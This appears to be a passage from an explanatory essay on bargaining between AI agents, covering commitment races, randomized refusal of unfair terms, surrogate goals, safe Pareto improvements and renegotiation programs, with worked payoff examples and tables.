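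Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AI systems, before they meet, each commit to punishing anyone who demands too much. One counts anything above the Nash solution as too much, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier case where a rule caps the first player's share at 60, the first player demands 50 if it follows the Nash solution, and the second demands 62.5 if it follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They then fight because their demands overlap by 12.5.

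One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race leads agents to commit while they are less capable than they will become. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. But people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its own code. The post gives the example of a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it.

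The post makes these strong claims tentatively, and its argument has a gap because committing early brings no advantage against an opponent that will not yield. If agents expected others to ignore early commitments, they would have little reason to race to commit. But an agent that wants to be known for ignoring early commitments must also establish this early, and it may meet another agent that has done the same.

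Conditional commitments make the race less urgent. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can rule out some terms early, such as any share below 50, and leave the rest of its program for later. It can also stop receiving information for a while, so that the other side gains nothing by committing to a high demand in the meantime. This is risky because the other side might do the same. A compulsory waiting period, during which both sides could see each other's commitments and withdraw their own, might be safer. But each would want the other to withdraw, so the rules would also have to settle who decides last.

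### Would they reach an equilibrium anyway?

Much of bargaining theory assumes that capable players reach a Nash equilibrium, which would prevent most of these clashes. According to DiGiovanni, dropping this assumption is one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining.

The best argument for keeping it is that agents learn. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players repeat a game, and their initial beliefs do not rule out what happens, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Experience also helped people in the experiments. In Berlin, first players lowered their demands over 60 rounds, and clashes between commitments became very rare in Jena. Software agents that make thousands of deals a day would have far more experience than these students, and could study records of each other's behaviour.

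However, a long record of small deals may be little help in predicting a single dispute with much higher stakes. The opponent has also been learning, so its past demands may reflect expectations it no longer holds. Agents of a similar design might predict each other accurately but misjudge agents of another kind. The argument from learning also holds only if the agents want to learn. Bob had a reason not to look at Alice's program, and the same reason can lead an agent to commit before it knows enough for an equilibrium to be likely.

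Accurate beliefs would not be enough to prevent clashes. In the population that mixes demands of 30 and 70, a third of meetings end in a clash even if everyone knows the proportions exactly. To avoid that, people would have to know what the particular person they meet will demand. Learning is therefore a good reason to expect few clashes in routine trade between familiar programs, but a poor reason to expect few in a crisis that happens once.

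### Refusing unfair terms at random

Other agents have reason to make high demands of a program that always gives way, but a program that never gives way causes clashes. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposes a policy between the two, under which an agent accepts unfair terms only if the other side also ends up with less than it would have got from a fair deal.

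In the demand game, a program can achieve this by refusing unfair demands some of the time. Suppose Bob thinks 50–50 is fair and Alice demands 60. If Bob's program accepts with probability 80%, Alice gets 48 on average, less than the 50 she could have had by asking for it. The probability has to fall as the demand rises. Under one such rule, every extra unit that Alice demands above 50 costs her 0.2 on average:

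| Alice's demand | Chance that Bob accepts | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 80% | 48 | 32 |
| 70 | 66% | 46 | 20 |
| 80 | 55% | 44 | 11 |
| 90 | 47% | 42 | 5 |

Once Alice has demanded 60, Bob gets 32 under this rule, compared with 40 if he always accepted. He benefits from the rule only if Alice learns of it before she chooses her demand and believes that he will keep to it. Programs that can read each other are well suited to meeting these two conditions.

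The policy works well against an opponent who asks for 60 only to see whether it succeeds, because she will ask for 50 instead. But if Alice really believes that 60–40 is fair, she may go on demanding 60, and the two lose 20 of the 100 on average. If Bob makes the demand, he asks for 50, which Alice considers 10 more than his fair share. Under the same rule, her program accepts 76% of the time, so each gets 38 on average and together they lose 24. If every refusal also starts a fight in which each side loses 20, the losses are even greater.

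Yudkowsky's own example doesn't use chance. Two players would get 8 each if they never cooperated. The first thinks a fair deal would give them 12 each, while the second thinks it would give the first player 11 and the second 13. Both can accept a worse deal, with 10 for the first and 11 for the second, because each sees the other getting less than it considers fair. They gain 5 of the 8 units that full cooperation would add. They would gain none if each insisted on its own idea of fairness.

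In a reply to the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. Alice would then get 50 and Bob 40, so only 10 would be lost. But Alice's idea of fairness would not affect her own payoff, so she could claim that 90 was fair for her and reduce Bob's share to 10 without reducing her own. Yudkowsky's version penalizes such a claim, and even a very small penalty would deter her if she cares only about her own share.

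A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes another way to make a clash less destructive, so that a slight disagreement about fairness causes a slight loss instead of a breakdown. Each side destroys part of what the other takes, and destroys more the further its own share falls short of its demand. With the comment's figures, two sides that both demand 51 end up with 47 each. If both demanded 60, the same formula would leave them with 20 each.

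All these policies need a standard of fairness, and Yudkowsky assumes one. They also need accurate information about the opponent's alternatives. Refusing a buyer's unfair terms does not discourage the buyer from offering them if the shop next door accepts them.

### Keeping the demands but removing the fight

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) leaves open how delegates will bargain for their principals. A safe Pareto improvement is a new set of instructions to the delegates that leaves every principal at least as well off as the old instructions would have, whatever the delegates would have done under the old ones. It is "safe" because nobody has to estimate how likely the delegates are to clash.

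Suppose two delegates divide 100, and a clash starts a fight in which each principal loses 20. The principals could forbid fighting, so that a clash leaves both with 0. Each clash would then do less harm, but the change can affect what the delegates demand. In the earlier mixed equilibrium with demands of 30 and 70, they would clash in 33% of meetings instead of 20%, and each side's expected payoff would still be 30.

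A surrogate goal avoids this problem. The principals agree on a harmless event, such as a public announcement that the talks have failed, and give each delegate the goal of avoiding it. The delegates must dislike the announcement exactly as much as their principals would dislike losing 20 in a fight. After a clash, the delegates make the announcement instead of fighting. Their incentives are the same as before, so they make the same demands and still clash in 20% of meetings. But their principals no longer lose 20 in each clash, so each expects about 34 instead of 30.

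Each principal gets 0 instead of −20 when the delegates clash and the same payoff as before when they agree, so neither principal is worse off, whatever the clash rate. This depends only on the delegates treating the new situation exactly like the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer base their theory on this kind of correspondence between the outcomes of two games.

In another example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead. Each side's chance of winning the lottery would equal its chance of winning the war. In Fearon's example, the lottery would be worth 50 to each side, compared with 30 from war. However, the two sides must agree on the odds, which is difficult if each has private reasons for confidence.

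Finding a safe improvement may also be hard in complicated games. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the problem is NP-complete under certain assumptions about how delegates play, so no known method solves every large case quickly. There is often more than one safe improvement. After a clash, the delegates could walk away with 0 each, or divide the money 50–50 or 60–40. All three are better for both sides than a fight, but the principals may disagree about which to use, and then they face the demand game again.

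### What renegotiation can guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for an improvement that each player would adopt without first agreeing on it with the other. Their basic renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program, called the default, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
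3. If both programs name the same replacement for that result, they carry it out. A replacement must leave both players at least as well off.
4. If they name different replacements, the result of the defaults stands.

In the scheduling example, the programs demand different slots by default, so there would be no meeting. If both programs replace this result with the third slot, each person gets 1 instead of 0.

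A player might fear that willingness to renegotiate will look like weakness. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players are certain it will not be punished: if two programs do not end up renegotiating, the other program responds just as it would have to the default alone. Under this assumption, every player does at least as well by adding renegotiation to a program as by leaving it out. This holds even if the players do not know each other's programs and are not in a Nash equilibrium.

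The programs must still specify the same replacement. A more advanced version makes this easier by having each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, and the players get an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each program can also vary its set depending on the other program, so a player can accept a poor deal from a stubborn opponent without offering the same deal to one who would have conceded more.

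DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, with these programs, each player is guaranteed at least the worst payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. The proof also requires each player to believe that the opponent will not respond by accepting less if the player adds only certain outcomes to their set. These outcomes must improve on the expected result and give the opponent no more than that result or the opponent's guaranteed minimum, whichever is higher. The proof also assumes that players who are indifferent choose the larger set.

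How much this guarantee is worth depends on what happens after a clash:

| Situation | Each side's payoff after a clash | Worst efficient payoff | Gain from the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dividing 100, with nothing lost in a clash | 0 | 0 | none |
| Dividing 100, with 20 lost by each side in a clash | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Fearon's war with even odds | 30 | 0 | none |

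In the simplest demand game, the guarantee adds nothing. The divisions 100–0 and 0–100 are both efficient, so each player's worst efficient payoff is zero, the same as in a breakdown. The guarantee adds nothing in Fearon's example either, because each side would rather fight than surrender the whole territory. It helps only when a clash is worse than giving the other side everything, as a nuclear war that destroyed both countries would be.

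DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no stronger guarantee follows from their assumptions, even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds and both players gain in each round. Suppose each player expects the other to eventually concede almost all of the 100, but only to an opponent who makes a small concession in every round. Each then concedes as little as possible. After the last round they might have 1 each, with 98 left unclaimed.

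### Does a safer clash encourage higher demands?

An *Update for readers* attached to a summary of the 2024 paper accepts Lukas Finnveden's objection that the argument for assuming nobody will punish a larger set of outcomes is "pretty questionable". If Alice's program always adds the extra outcomes, Bob may have a reason to accept fewer outcomes from her than he otherwise would. The proposed fix is for Alice to add them only if this does not make Bob less accommodating. The update calls this promising but does not express much confidence that it works.

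The same problem can arise when the players choose their defaults. A high demand is less risky if a clash no longer leads to a fight, so a player who expects the other to renegotiate may start with a higher demand. The theorem compares a given program with the same program plus renegotiation, so it does not show that players would keep the same defaults once they could renegotiate.

Despite this effect, renegotiation can be worthwhile when the stakes are high enough. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a clash, and renegotiation reduced that loss to zero but doubled the chance of a clash from 1% to 2%. Each side would avoid an expected loss of 10 and lose at most 1 on average from the extra missed deals, since nobody can get more than 100. In the 30/70 example, where the loss from a fight is only 20, higher demands could cancel the whole benefit.

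### Could real systems do this?

Simple versions of these commitments already exist. Tennenholtz mentions eBay's agents, which bid on behalf of users but don't read each other's instructions. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain, could make one party's payment depend on another party's contract. Countries could pass climate laws that bind them only if other countries pass matching ones.

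These theorems assume that players can read each other's programs exactly and check that they have the required form. Players can do this with a short contract but not with a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. An opponent could test a copy of the model, but the owner might change the prompt or switch to another version before the negotiation. A trusted third party could hold both systems and run them unchanged, playing much the same part as the umpire in Nash's theory.

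DiGiovanni lists techniques that AI developers might use, such as training a model further to give it a surrogate goal, or verifying its commitments with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The training could have side effects. A delegate that had learned to avoid a harmless announcement might give up too much to avoid it in other situations, or might stop trying to avoid it under pressure. According to the *Update for readers*, renegotiation does not require changing the agent's general goals, because it can apply to bargaining alone.

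DiGiovanni also suggests putting the renegotiation step in separate software around the model. The model would choose a demand, and the software would replace a fight with a harmless breakdown if the other side's software did the same. This seems the most practical option, because each side would have to inspect only a short program and confirm that the model could not bypass it.

Letting the parties read each other's programs also creates a problem when they have private information, which DiGiovanni's model leaves out. A program that contains the lowest price its owner would accept reveals that price to anyone who reads it. The owner could hide the price, but then the opponent could not check what the program would do.

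Even if the software works as intended, the model might raise its demands once a clash no longer leads to a fight. Developers could test for this beforehand by running the same negotiations with and without the software and comparing the demands.
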